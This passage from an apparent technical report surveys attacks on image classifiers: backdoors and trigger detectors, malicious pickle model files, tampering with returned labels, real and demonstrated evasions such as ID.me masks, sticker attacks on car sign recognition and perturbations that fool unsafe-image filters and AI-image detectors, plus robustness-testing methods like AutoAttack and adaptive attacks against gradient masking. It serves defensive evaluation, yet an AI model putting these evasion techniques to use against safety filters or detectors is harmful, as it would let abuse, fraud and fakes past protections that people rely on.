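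These are laboratory results, and the attacker has to anticipate the victim's task well enough to collect similar pictures. Jin and colleagues do not claim that the attack works on unrelated tasks. They also tested seven defences. Six either did not reliably remove the backdoor, removed it only with a large loss of accuracy, or failed after further fine-tuning on clean data. The seventh, CLIP-Inspector, found and repaired the backdoor but works only on CLIP models.

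### Searching for an unknown trigger

A robustness test would probably miss such a backdoor. The tester measures clean accuracy on pictures without the trigger, where the model behaves normally. The tester then alters the pictures within a small budget, such as 4/255, which is far too small to add a yellow square to a stop sign. Blur and noise are also unlikely to produce one. A faint trigger might fit within the budget, but if a gradient attack found it, the tester would record it as just another adversarial example, because undefended classifiers have so many.

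Specialised detectors search for the trigger itself. Neural Cleanse works out, for each label, how small a patch would be enough to make other pictures receive that label. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the rest, the detector flags the model. STRIP and NEO check incoming pictures for triggers instead. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SecurityNet*, tried all three on public classifiers that developers had trained for high accuracy on CIFAR-10 or on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers:

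| Detector | CIFAR-10 models flagged | SVHN models flagged | Running time for one CIFAR-10 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 20.9% | 13.7% | 802 seconds |
| STRIP | 0% | 0% | 32 seconds |
| NEO | 0% | 0% | 18 seconds |

Zhang and colleagues assumed that all these models were clean, so they counted every flag as a false alarm. If some of the models contained backdoors, Neural Cleanse's true false-alarm rate would be lower. The researchers found that the patterns behind the flags did not resemble triggers. One showed the outline of a bird, for the label "bird", and another the digit 8, so the detector had to alter most of the object to change the label. This is good evidence against a trigger like a small sticker, but weaker against a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, like the one Jin and colleagues used.

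The zeros for STRIP and NEO depend less on the assumption, because Zhang and colleagues chose the test pictures themselves and knew that they contained no triggers. But a program that never raised an alarm would also have scored zero on those pictures, so the zeros don't measure how many backdoors the two detectors would miss.

False alarms are a serious problem if backdoors are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 models on a website had a backdoor and a detector found every one. With a false-alarm rate of 20.9%, the detector would flag about 210 of every 1,000 models, and 209 of those would be clean. Neural Cleanse is also slow. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a data set with as many classes as ImageNet would take at least 100 times as long, which comes to about 22 hours per model.

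Since inspection is unreliable, the main safeguard is provenance, a record of who trained the model, on what data and with what software. Google (2023) called inspection "insufficient to determine whether bad behaviors were injected" and recommended signed provenance records. In 2025 Google, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer released a stable library for signing models, which lets users verify that they have exactly the model its developers made (Google, 2025). The developer computes a signature from the model file with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one weight has changed.

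A signature does not help if the developer is the attacker, or if someone poisoned the data before the developer trained the model. ReversingLabs' *AI and transparency* warns of a false sense of security, because a signature shows that nobody has altered the model since signing, not that the model is good. A signature on Google's original classifier would also not match the file Wightman produced when he converted it for timm. A careful user of that file would need Wightman's signature as well, and a record of what he changed.

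### Altered weights and files that run code

An attacker who has no influence over training can still tamper with the finished model file, but must then get it to the victim, for instance by publishing their own model or replacing a file on a server. Editing the weights may be enough to change the output. In one scenario on OWASP's list, a bank uses a classifier to read handwritten cheques, and an attacker changes its parameters so that it reads "5" as "2". The bank would not notice until someone compared the amounts with the cheques. OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats* recommends protecting stored weights with access controls and checksums, which are short codes computed from a file that change if the file does.

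Some model files can also run code. Python, the language most people use to run these models, has a format called pickle that stores an object as instructions for rebuilding it. These instructions can call other functions, including functions that start programs. An attacker can add such a call to a working classifier and upload it. When the victim loads the file, the call runs with the victim's permissions, and the classifier still loads as usual. The hidden code may copy passwords, give the attacker remote access or replace the function that returns the labels. A robustness test can't prevent this, because the tester has to load the file before testing the classifier.

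Scans of Hugging Face have produced very different numbers because they count different things. A pickle file is not necessarily malicious, and many harmless files contain calls that an attacker could also use. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) uses "malicious" only for models that carry out dangerous operations, such as opening a network connection or running commands, without the user's knowledge.

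The largest figures combine dangerous files with merely questionable ones. According to *4M Models Scanned* (2025), Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face, had found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models by April 2025. *DITTO* (2026) reports the labels that Hugging Face's own scanner gave to 8,859 files from recent, popular repositories: 5,840 were "safe", 2,998 "caution" and only 21 "unsafe". These labels are not a count of attacks, and the rate depends on which ones are included. Files labelled "caution" or "unsafe" made up 34% of the total, but "unsafe" files alone made up 0.2%.

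*Models Are Codes* (2024) went further and reviewed suspicious code by hand. Over three months, it scanned a copy of Hugging Face kept by the Chinese company Ant Group. One Python function on its list of risky calls, getattr, appeared in 3,775 pickle models, but it confirmed only 91 models of all formats as malicious, along with 9 scripts for loading data sets. The copy held roughly 660,000 models, so if the scan covered them all, about 1 in 7,000 was confirmed malicious.

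Even working attack code does not prove that anyone meant harm. The security company JFrog flagged about 100 models, around 20% of which opened a connection that let an outsider control the user's computer. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, JFrog acknowledged that other security researchers may have uploaded some of them. Scanners also miss some malicious models. ReversingLabs found two that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged, probably because their makers had compressed them in an unusual format. PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them, which would have protected some users. Hugging Face has since added more scanners, including VirusTotal (2025), whose results users can see before they download a file.

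These counts cover code in all kinds of models, so they don't show how many image classifiers have backdoors in their weights. Safetensors, the best-known safe file format, stores weights as plain numbers with no instructions to run. This prevents a model file from starting a program when someone loads it, but it doesn't prevent the weights themselves from containing a backdoor.

The pickle file format is still common. *Models Are Codes* found it in over 55% of models, and *DITTO* found it in 9.3% of recent popular repositories. The samples differ too much to show how quickly developers are abandoning the format.

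### Changing the label after classification

The third point of attack is the returned result. A classifier usually sends its result to another program, which may store it, display it or act on it. An attacker who controls the connection, the database or the receiving program can replace the label. Suppose the upload filter described earlier gives a picture an 86% probability of being explicit and returns "block". The attacker changes the message to "allow", and the website publishes the picture. The moderator sees an ordinary approval, though any records kept by the classifier itself still contain the correct answer.

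OWASP calls this an output integrity attack and lists it as ML09:2023 in its ten main security risks for machine learning. In July 2026, OWASP still described the list as a draft under frequent revision. It gives the hypothetical example of an attacker who changes a model's diagnoses at a hospital, so that patients receive the wrong treatment. Most of the remedies are ordinary cybersecurity measures.

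A tester who downloads the classifier and attacks it on his own computer will not detect an attacker changing the website's labels, because his results do not pass through the website's systems. Testing the complete website could reveal the changes only if the attacker was making them during the test and the tester knew what the classifier had originally returned.

OWASP recommends digital signatures on results, encrypted connections and tamper-evident logs. RAND also lists encrypting data sent between models and applications as a protection against ML09. Encryption stops an outsider from changing the label in transit, but not someone who has broken into the database where the label is stored. A signature protects the label there too, if the receiving program checks the signature and the attacker has not obtained the signing key.

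The classifier's server should sign the label together with a checksum of the picture, the time and the model version. If it signed only the word "allow", an attacker could copy a signed approval from a harmless picture and attach it to an explicit one. The checksum lets the receiving program reject an approval that belongs to a different picture. The program will still accept a wrong label from a backdoored classifier, because the server signs whatever label the classifier returns.

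## How altered labels lead to security failures and misinformation

A wrong label does no harm until a person or a program acts on it. The attacker usually needs four things to go his way:

1. The picture reaches the classifier with the alteration intact.
2. The classifier returns the label he wants, or a score on his side of the threshold.
3. The rest of the system acts on that label, and no other check overrules it.
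4. The person at the end, such as a bank customer, a driver or a newspaper reader, doesn't notice the problem in time.

If a fraudster crops a logo on a fake login page, the change easily survives a screenshot and reaches the phishing detector. For the attack to succeed, the detector must then miss the logo, the browser's other defences must let the page through, and the customer must trust the page enough to type in a password. Most robustness tests measure only the classifier's output. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues separately studied how users perceive phishing pages that evade detectors.

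There are three kinds of evidence for such attacks. In an observed attack, someone with a motive of their own tried to deceive a working system. In a demonstration, researchers did the same to find out whether it was possible. A hypothetical attack has only been described, like OWASP's example of an attacker who changes a hospital's diagnoses.

### Disguises at an identity check

The attempts to fool ID.me are observed attacks. During the pandemic, this US company verified applicants for state unemployment benefits with software that compared a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the people behind the 80,000 attempts in late 2020 wore masks, showed pictures or videos of other people, or used deepfakes (images or videos in which a model has generated someone's likeness). They wanted to claim benefits in other people's names.

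These fraudsters had little reason to compute a perturbation. The software checks whether the face on camera resembles the one on the document, and a fraudster can create that resemblance with a mask or photograph without knowing anything about the model. A change as small as 4/255 would probably be lost when the camera recorded it. They also had no copy of the weights, and finding a perturbation by trial and error could have meant submitting many applications. A deepfake does take computation, but its maker uses it to improve the likeness and doesn't need to know how the classifier works.

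The 80,000 figure counts only the attempts that ID.me detected, including failed ones. In News 6's *Cyber thieves using 3D masks to deceive unemployment video security* (2021), ID.me's chief executive, Blake Hall, said masks were used in roughly 2% of new jobless applications nationwide. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that about 77,000 people a day were signing up with ID.me. Two percent of that would be 1,540 a day, whereas the 80,000 attempts come to about 435 a day. But not all new users were claiming benefits, and the company was growing fast, so the figures neither contradict nor confirm each other.

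ID.me also had a commercial interest in the size of the problem. Motherboard's *Facial recognition failures are locking people out of unemployment systems* reported that Hall's estimate of national unemployment fraud rose from $100 billion in February 2021 to $400 billion a few months later. Hall replied that the station that reported the lower figure had not quoted him directly, that his estimate at the time was around $200 billion, and that he had raised it because of later data.

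At least one fraudster passed all the checks. US federal prosecutors said in 2022 that a New Jersey man had verified fake driver's licences through ID.me as part of a $2.5 million scheme, and Vassilev and colleagues add that he wore various wigs. PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing ID.me Identity Verification*, which seems to describe the same man, lists at least 180 false claims in California and at least $3.4 million in payments. If the licences carried photographs of him in a wig, the face matcher correctly identified him as the person pictured, and the fraud succeeded mainly because the forged licences were accepted. The wigs may have mainly hidden the fact that one man was applying under many names.

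According to Krebs on Security, ID.me supplemented the face match with requests for utility bills and details of the applicant's phone service, and with a live video call if documents were missing or something looked suspicious. Such checks can stop a fraudster whom the classifier has accepted, but they also demand more of honest applicants. Human Rights Watch's *Facial Recognition Problems Denying US Workers Unemployment Lifeline* (2021) describes a Texas woman, whom it calls Lucy, who was on food stamps and barely making rent. Although no attacker was involved, the state rejected her application because she had failed the automated identity check, and she never received the benefits. Other things being equal, a company that requires a closer match to stop more masks will also reject more people like her.

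### Phishing pages that a detector was unsure about

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for real attacks in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then asked a cybersecurity company for data from a phishing detector that its customers were using. The detector combines several models that examine an image of a web page and passes uncertain cases to human analysts.

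According to Vassilev and colleagues' account of the study, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain. The fraudsters had cropped, masked or blurred parts of the pages. None of the 100 showed signs of optimisation. Apruzzese and colleagues say in their slides that such tricks have been known for decades and still work against modern systems.

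The slides give about 9,000 uncertain samples for July 2022 instead of 4,600. The two figures may count different subsets, but neither source explains the difference. The difference matters little, because the 100 cannot be used to calculate an attack rate with either count. The vast majority of the uncertain pages were unlike anything in the training data, and the researchers examined only a small part of the rest.

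These are observed attacks, but they may not have harmed anyone. The alterations made the detector's classifications uncertain, and an analyst could still have blocked the pages, though some customers may have entered their passwords first. Pages that the detector confidently misclassified as legitimate would not appear in the sample, because it includes only uncertain classifications.

### Academic attacks on commercial cars

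Road signs are the standard illustration of how an adversarial example could kill someone. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), one of the earlier tests outside the laboratory, claimed to have consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition under real driving conditions. The test covered only one system, however, so it doesn't show how often such attacks work on other cars.

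Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, each from a different major brand, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which they presented at the security conference NDSS 2025. They rebuilt three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the camera, and generated each one using two freely available object detectors. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed-limit signs, which gave five combinations of car and sign and 30 tests, each run three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign to the driver when it should have.

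| Attack | Success against unseen models in the original paper | Successful tests on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 tests. In the other two, which both used the stop sign and the same car, it worked all three times. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The attack with the best published record failed every test, so success against academic models was a poor predictor of which cars an attack would fool.

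With only three runs per test, an attack that works half the time would still fail all three in one test out of eight, so some of the 28 failed attacks may work some of the time. The two success rates also measure different things. Earlier researchers usually counted the video frames in which a model missed the sign, while Wang and colleagues looked at what the driver saw.

Some cars keep a detected sign in memory after it disappears. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models still treated the sign as present. An attacker therefore has to fool such a car only once to make a false sign appear, but to hide a real sign he has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it.

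Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of hiding it all ten times. A false sign that the car notices only 10% of the time has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, chance of registering at least once. The real figures would differ because successive video frames resemble each other, but a hiding attack must still work every time, while a false sign needs to register only once. Wang and colleagues recalculated the success rates of earlier hiding attacks, which had been about 50% to 90%, and some fell to 6.6% or less, even though the attacker knew the model's weights.

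Memory can't fully explain the failures, though. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, while the car that two of them worked on has memory for stop signs. Differences between the recognition models probably matter too.

The tests took place in a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons at 5 miles per hour, and they checked only what the dashboard displayed. They showed that the attacks can make the display missing or false, but it is still a hypothesis that this could lead to a collision. A driver who can see the stop sign through the windscreen may stop anyway, although a car that brakes based on its own reading of signs lacks that safeguard.

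Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. The true share could be much smaller, because the estimate counts all the cars sold by five brands, while the researchers tested only one model from each of four brands.

### Filters for unsafe pictures

Websites use image-safety filters to find sexual, violent or hateful pictures, and image-generation companies use them to check new pictures before users see them. A site may publish a picture the filter misses without anyone having looked at it, and a user loses a legitimate post when the filter flags a harmless picture.

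*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested eight filters on about 10,000 photographs and AI-generated images that the researchers had labelled by hand. Five filters were conventional classifiers, and three used general models that answer questions about pictures. The study scored each filter from 0 to 1 with F1, which combines the share of flagged pictures that are really unsafe with the share of unsafe pictures that the filter flags. The average score was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking pictures but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. Even the best filter, which used OpenAI's GPT-4V, missed some neo-Nazi symbols in tattoos.

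Those scores are for pictures that had not been altered to fool the filter. Some filters trained only on photographs, including NSFW_Detector and NudeNet, did worse on AI-generated images. When Qu and colleagues tested deliberate alterations, most filters were easier to fool with AI-generated images than with photographs. Filters trained from scratch, such as NudeNet, were the most vulnerable. Those based on general models held up better but were still vulnerable. GPT-4V has since had several successors, so the ranking may be out of date. The weak results on hate and self-harm suggest that users may often be able to post such pictures without altering them.

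### Two ways to be wrong about authenticity

A detector of AI-generated images is a classifier with two labels, so it can make two kinds of error. If it labels a fake as authentic, it gives doubtful readers a reason to believe the image. A busy fact-checker may stop checking the image or cite the result in a published verdict. If the detector labels an authentic photograph as fake, readers may dismiss real evidence, and anyone the photograph embarrasses can point to the label. A fact-checker then has to find the photographer or the original file to correct the error.

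Moving the detector's threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If the operator raises the score required to label a picture fake, the detector will mislabel fewer real photographs but miss more fakes.

An attacker can more easily get a fake image labeled as real than a real photograph labeled as fake. He makes the fake himself, so he can alter it before anyone else sees it. To discredit a real photograph, he has to spread an altered copy and hope that people test that copy, because the original would still receive the right label.

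A fake image can also do damage before anyone checks it. In 2023, an AI-generated image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread on social media and affected the stock market, even though people quickly exposed it as fake (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025). That deception did not depend on fooling a detector, but *RAID*, the 2025 paper, later used the image to demonstrate how one can be fooled. Sightengine, a commercial detector, rated the original image fake with 70% confidence. After Eddoubi and colleagues added a perturbation computed on a different, public detector, Sightengine rated it real with 91% confidence.

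### RAID and the detectors of AI-generated images

RAID is a collection of altered pictures for testing such detectors. Eddoubi and colleagues took 4,800 real pictures and had four image generators each produce a counterpart from the caption, which gave 24,000 pictures. They altered every picture under three ℓ∞ budgets (8/255, 16/255 and 32/255), producing 72,000 adversarial examples, 57,600 from AI-generated pictures and 14,400 from real ones. The current release holds 216,000 because they repeated the process with two more attacks, but all their main results use the original 72,000.

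They computed the changes with projected gradient descent against seven detectors at once, following the average of their gradients. A change computed on only one of the three detectors that use CLIP usually fooled the other two but barely affected two of the detectors with a different design. An attacker who doesn't know which design a detector uses therefore does better with changes that work against all of them.

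The seven detectors come from published research, but four of them did so badly on the unaltered pictures that Eddoubi and colleagues retrained them before the attack. Before retraining, two of those four ranked the pictures slightly worse than chance. The results are therefore not failure rates for the detectors as users would download them.

The main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen AI-generated image gets a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. At 0, the detector gives every real image a higher "fake" score than every AI-generated one, so changing the threshold can't fix it. RAID's "attack success rate" is the relative fall in AUROC, whereas elsewhere the term means the share of images whose label changed. A detector that drops from 0.99 to 0.26 therefore has an attack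 success rate of about 74%.

With pixel changes limited to 16/255 and full access to the weights, the attack lowered the AUROC of all seven detectors to 0.05 or below. Eddoubi and colleagues then left out each detector in turn and attacked it with changes computed on the other six. AUROC fell to between 0.02 and 0.36. Random noise within the same limit lowered AUROC by at most 16% on average, compared with 65% to 87% for the attack.

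The fairest test of the finished collection uses detectors that played no part in making it. Eddoubi and colleagues ran five that other groups had trained:

| Detector | AUROC, unaltered | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

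Every detector got worse, but by widely varying amounts, and the near-total failures under direct attack did not carry over to all of them. At 16/255, OmniAID and DDA ranked most pairs of pictures in the wrong order, while the other three remained somewhat better than chance. Four simpler detectors that the researchers built fell from 0.82–0.89 to 0.65–0.75.

AUROC combines two errors, labeling real pictures as fake and AI-generated pictures as real, because the researchers altered both kinds of picture. The table doesn't show how often a detector would label a real photograph as fake at the threshold its users have chosen. The larger changes may also be visible. Eddoubi and colleagues explicitly avoid calling them imperceptible and describe those at 16/255 and 32/255 as clearly measurable.

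Websites often compress uploaded pictures, which can damage the perturbation before it reaches a detector. At 16/255, ordinary JPEG compression reduced the loss of AUROC on the three CLIP-based detectors from 87–98% to 45–67%. The other four still lost 56–83%. Shrinking the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels weakened the attack much more, but it also destroys most of what they show. The researchers had not designed the perturbation to survive compression or shrinking, and an attacker who did might preserve more of its effect.

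They also tried two commercial services on 50 AI-generated pictures, before and after the alteration. Sightengine recognised 66% of the originals as AI-generated and none of the altered versions. HIVE's rate fell from 60% to 44%, a difference of only eight pictures. Both services accepted more than a third of the unaltered fakes as real, so a forger could generate several pictures and publish one that passes without altering it. These rates are rough because the test used only 50 pictures.

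RAID demonstrates that a detector's score can be manipulated, but not what happens afterward. It is a hypothesis that a newsroom would publish a false verdict because of a manipulated score, and a newsroom that also looked for the picture's source might well avoid the mistake.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

The cases in which someone computed changes against a model are all demonstrations:

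| Case | Kind of evidence | Changes computed against a model |
|---|---|---|
| Masks, deepfakes and wigs at ID.me | Observed attack | None reported |
| Cropped, masked or blurred phishing pages | Observed attack | None found |
| Stickers that hide road signs from cars | Demonstration | Yes |
| Altered pictures against safety filters | Demonstration | Yes |
| Altered pictures against AI-image detectors | Demonstration | Yes |
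| False fact-check based on a manipulated score | Hypothesis | – |

Many people who run security systems conclude that the research addresses the wrong threat. At a seminar in 2022, attendees from industry told Apruzzese and colleagues that "real attackers guess". An attacker picks the easiest method that works, and cropping an image takes almost no effort. Attackers also face a whole system, such as Facebook's layered spam detection. Its first layers are there to stop attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The verdict combines several layers and comes with a delay, so an attacker testing small changes gets little useful feedback.

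Experience may also help attackers more than computation does. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Apruzzese and colleagues report that both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. The third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winner submitted last, so using fewer queries may have taken more working time. Researchers rarely measure that time. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences, and only three gave any cost in money.

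*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, most from a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. In some, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wants. In others, academics had attacked a working product without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to. As recently as May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeated that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to get past a network intrusion detector. Those detectors examine network traffic, which an attacker can't alter as freely as a picture.

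Attackers can search systematically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one, in a search otherwise similar to a gradient-based one. The paper is about malicious files, but the Square Attack works on images in much the same way. So even if attackers don't compute gradients, they may still be optimising their attacks. And if a simple trick such as cropping an image is enough to confuse a phishing detector, the detector is fragile whether or not anyone tries a stronger attack.

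The second reply is that investigators would probably miss a computed attack. ID.me's staff could recognise a mask, but a small perturbation leaves the picture looking normal, and people may have no reason to look again at a picture that an upload filter has approved. The phishing study could also have missed such attacks, because it drew its cases from pages to which the detector gave uncertain scores. If a fraudster had kept lowering the "malicious" score after the label changed, as Biggio and colleagues advised, the page would have passed as harmless and never reached the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

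The observed cases support the practitioners' view that crops, masks and blurs should be tested first, because fraudsters have actually used them. But the evidence for ignoring computed attacks comes mostly from closed systems, where the attacker has no weights and gets poor feedback. With a public classifier, the attacker can download the weights. Eddoubi and colleagues ran their attack on seven detectors in eight hours on one graphics processor. That is 1.2 seconds per picture, even if the eight hours covered only one of the three budgets. Setting up the attack still takes skill, but free software has made it easier. If operators of public classifiers learn to catch crops and blurs, a gradient attack on a downloaded copy may well be the next easiest option.

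## How a robustness test decides that a classifier has failed

A website operator can download the public classifier too and attack it before a stranger does. Whether the classifier passes depends partly on seven choices the tester makes. The right-hand column lists the choices behind RobustBench's ranking of CIFAR-10 classifiers, which Croce and colleagues set up:

| Part of the test | Choice in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking |
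|---|---|
| Model | One network that always gives the same answer to the same picture |
| Images | CIFAR-10 test pictures |
| Permitted change | Up to 8/255 in every colour value |
| Search method | AutoAttack, plus any stronger attack that others report |
| Limit on the search | AutoAttack's fixed numbers of steps and queries |
| Metric | Robust accuracy |
| Pass mark | None, because the site ranks models |

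Testers use different metrics and pass marks, which causes much of the confusion about failure rates. Two testers can run the same attack on the same pictures and report very different rates.

### Four metrics

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that keep their correct label under attack. For n images and a budget of ε, its exact definition is

RA(ε) = (number of images with argmax f(x + δ) = y for every δ of size at most ε) / n

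The attack success rate is usually the share of initially correct images whose label the attack changes. If CA is the clean accuracy, then

ASR(ε) = (CA − RA(ε)) / CA

Some researchers instead divide by all the test images and count any image the model misclassified before the attack as a success. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of attack programs, does this, so its attack success rate is 1 − RA(ε).

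A tester can also leave the budget open and measure the smallest successful perturbation for each picture:

d(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that argmax f(x + δ) ≠ y

Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of pictures for which d(x), the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier wrong, is larger than ε. Suppose d(x) for five pictures is 0, 1, 3, 6 and 20 steps on the 0–255 scale. The classifier gets the first picture wrong without any perturbation, so clean accuracy is 80%. Robust accuracy is 40% at 4/255 and 20% at 8/255.

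The test failure rate counts tests, not pictures. If a model fails whenever its accuracy falls by more than t percentage points, then

TFR(t) = (number of tests with a loss of more than t points) / (number of tests)

Take an invented model with 80% clean accuracy and put it through five tests:

| Test | Points lost | Accuracy left | Attack success rate (initially correct images) | Attack success rate (all images) |
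|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 79.2% | 1% | 20.8% |
| B | 2.4 | 77.6% | 3% | 22.4% |
| C | 6 | 74% | 7.5% | 26% |
| D | 24 | 56% | 30% | 44% |
| E | 60 | 20% | 75% | 80% |

If the pass mark allows a loss of 1 point of accuracy, the model fails four of the five tests, so its test failure rate is 80%. If it allows a loss of 5, 10 or 30 points, the rate is 60%, 40% or 20%, respectively. The tester can also change the rate by choosing different tests. Adding five mild tests that each lower the model's accuracy by half a point reduces the rate at a pass mark of 5 points from 60% to 30%, although the model is as easy to fool as before.

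A model that "failed 40% of attacks" may therefore have lost more than 10 points in two tests out of five, and the attacks did not necessarily fool it on 40% of the pictures. The 2023 survey of public repositories used pass-fail scores of this kind.

An attacker who knows about all five methods would use test E. If all five are attacks with the same budget, robust accuracy is at most 20%, and it could be 0% if the attacks fool the model on different pictures. The average accuracy over the five tests is 61%, which would make the model look far more robust. Croce and colleagues repeat the criticism that DEEPSEC, an earlier test platform, reported averages over several attacks instead of the worst case.

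### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

An attack that changes a picture's label within the budget proves that the picture is vulnerable. If the attack fails, an adversarial example may still exist somewhere the attack didn't search. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a better attack may lower the measured value.

A robustness test cannot try every permitted change. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and a budget of 8/255 lets each take up to 17 whole-number values, which allows up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ pictures. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy under such budgets is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so nobody knows an efficient general method.

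Some defences come with a mathematical proof that no permitted change can alter the label of certain pictures. The share of such pictures is a lower bound on the network's accuracy under attack. For one small network on RobustBench, a proof covers 32.24% of the pictures and AutoAttack leaves 32.64% correctly classified, so the true accuracy under attack lies between those figures. But this network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly. For most other networks, the provable share is far below the measured one or nobody has calculated it, so the tester has to rely on the strength of the attack.

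### AutoAttack

A tester can tighten the upper bound by running several attacks and counting a picture as fooled if any of them succeeds. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack on this principle. It runs four attacks, each only on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to fool:

1. Auto-PGD follows the gradient of the ordinary loss, like PGD, but chooses its own step size. It begins with steps of twice the budget. At fixed checkpoints it halves them if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, and then continues from the best picture so far.
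2. A second version of Auto-PGD uses a different loss and aims at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels in turn.
3. FAB looks for the smallest change that carries the picture across the decision boundary, again towards nine wrong labels.
4. The Square Attack makes up to 5,000 queries and ignores the gradient.

Each run of a gradient attack takes 100 steps. The settings are the same for every model because testers who chose them by hand often chose poorly, especially for the step size.

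The second loss protects against a numerical problem. In the cat example, the raw scores were 2.0 for cat, 1.6 for fox and 0.1 for dog. If a developer multiplies all three by 1,000, the classifier returns the same labels as before. But the fox's probability is now about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, which ordinary 32-bit software rounds to zero. The loss becomes flat, every slope is zero, and PGD doesn't move. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio, is

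DLR = −(score of the correct label − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

The ratio for the cat is −0.4/1.9, or −0.21, whether or not the scores are multiplied. It becomes positive exactly when the classifier picks the wrong label. The formula needs scores for at least three labels, or four in the version that aims at chosen labels, so a tester has to replace this part of AutoAttack for an upload filter with only two labels.

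Croce and Hein ran each attack separately on published defences. Four of their CIFAR-10 networks show why one attack is not enough. The first is from Mądry and colleagues, the next two are from Chan and colleagues and Pang and colleagues, and the last uses a defence called k-Winners-Take-All:

| Robust accuracy after | Mądry | Chan | Pang | k-Winners-Take-All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack (clean accuracy) | 87.14% | 93.79% | 93.52% | 79.28% |
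| Auto-PGD, ordinary loss | 44.75% | 2.06% | 89.48% | 39.99% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR loss | 44.28% | 0.53% | 0.00% | 32.34% |
| FAB | 44.75% | 58.13% | 0.00% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 71.43% | 35.82% | 20.44% |
| All four (AutoAttack) | 44.04% | 0.26% | 0.00% | 18.50% |
| Figure in the original paper | 47.04% | 15.5% | 31.4% | 52.4% |

A tester who used only the first attack on Pang and colleagues' network would have concluded that it was nearly immune, although an attacker can fool it on every picture. A classifier's accuracy against all the attacks combined can also be lower than its accuracy against any single one, because different attacks succeed on different pictures.

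Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models and found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper's figure for all but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Many of these overestimates came from gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are of little use to an attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways this happens by design. A defence may include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. It may change the picture or the network at random, so the gradients differ from one run to the next. Or it may pass the picture through so many computations that the gradients shrink towards zero or become extremely large.

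Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as resistant to white-box attackers. Seven relied on obscuring the gradients that attackers use, and the researchers broke six of these completely and the other partially.

Some results should make a reader suspect gradient masking:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
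- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.
- The attack falls short of 100% success even with an unlimited budget. It should always reach 100%, since the attacker could replace the picture altogether.

Once testers know how a defence blocks an attack, they can design an adaptive attack to get around it. Suppose a developer rounds every colour value to a multiple of 16 before classification. The rounded value has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation returns nothing useful. Athalye and colleagues run the picture forwards through the complete system, including the rounding, and then compute the slopes as if the rounding step had left its input unchanged. These slopes are slightly wrong, but they are good enough over many steps.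 For random defences, testers average the slopes over many runs, much as the makers of printed stickers average over camera angles.

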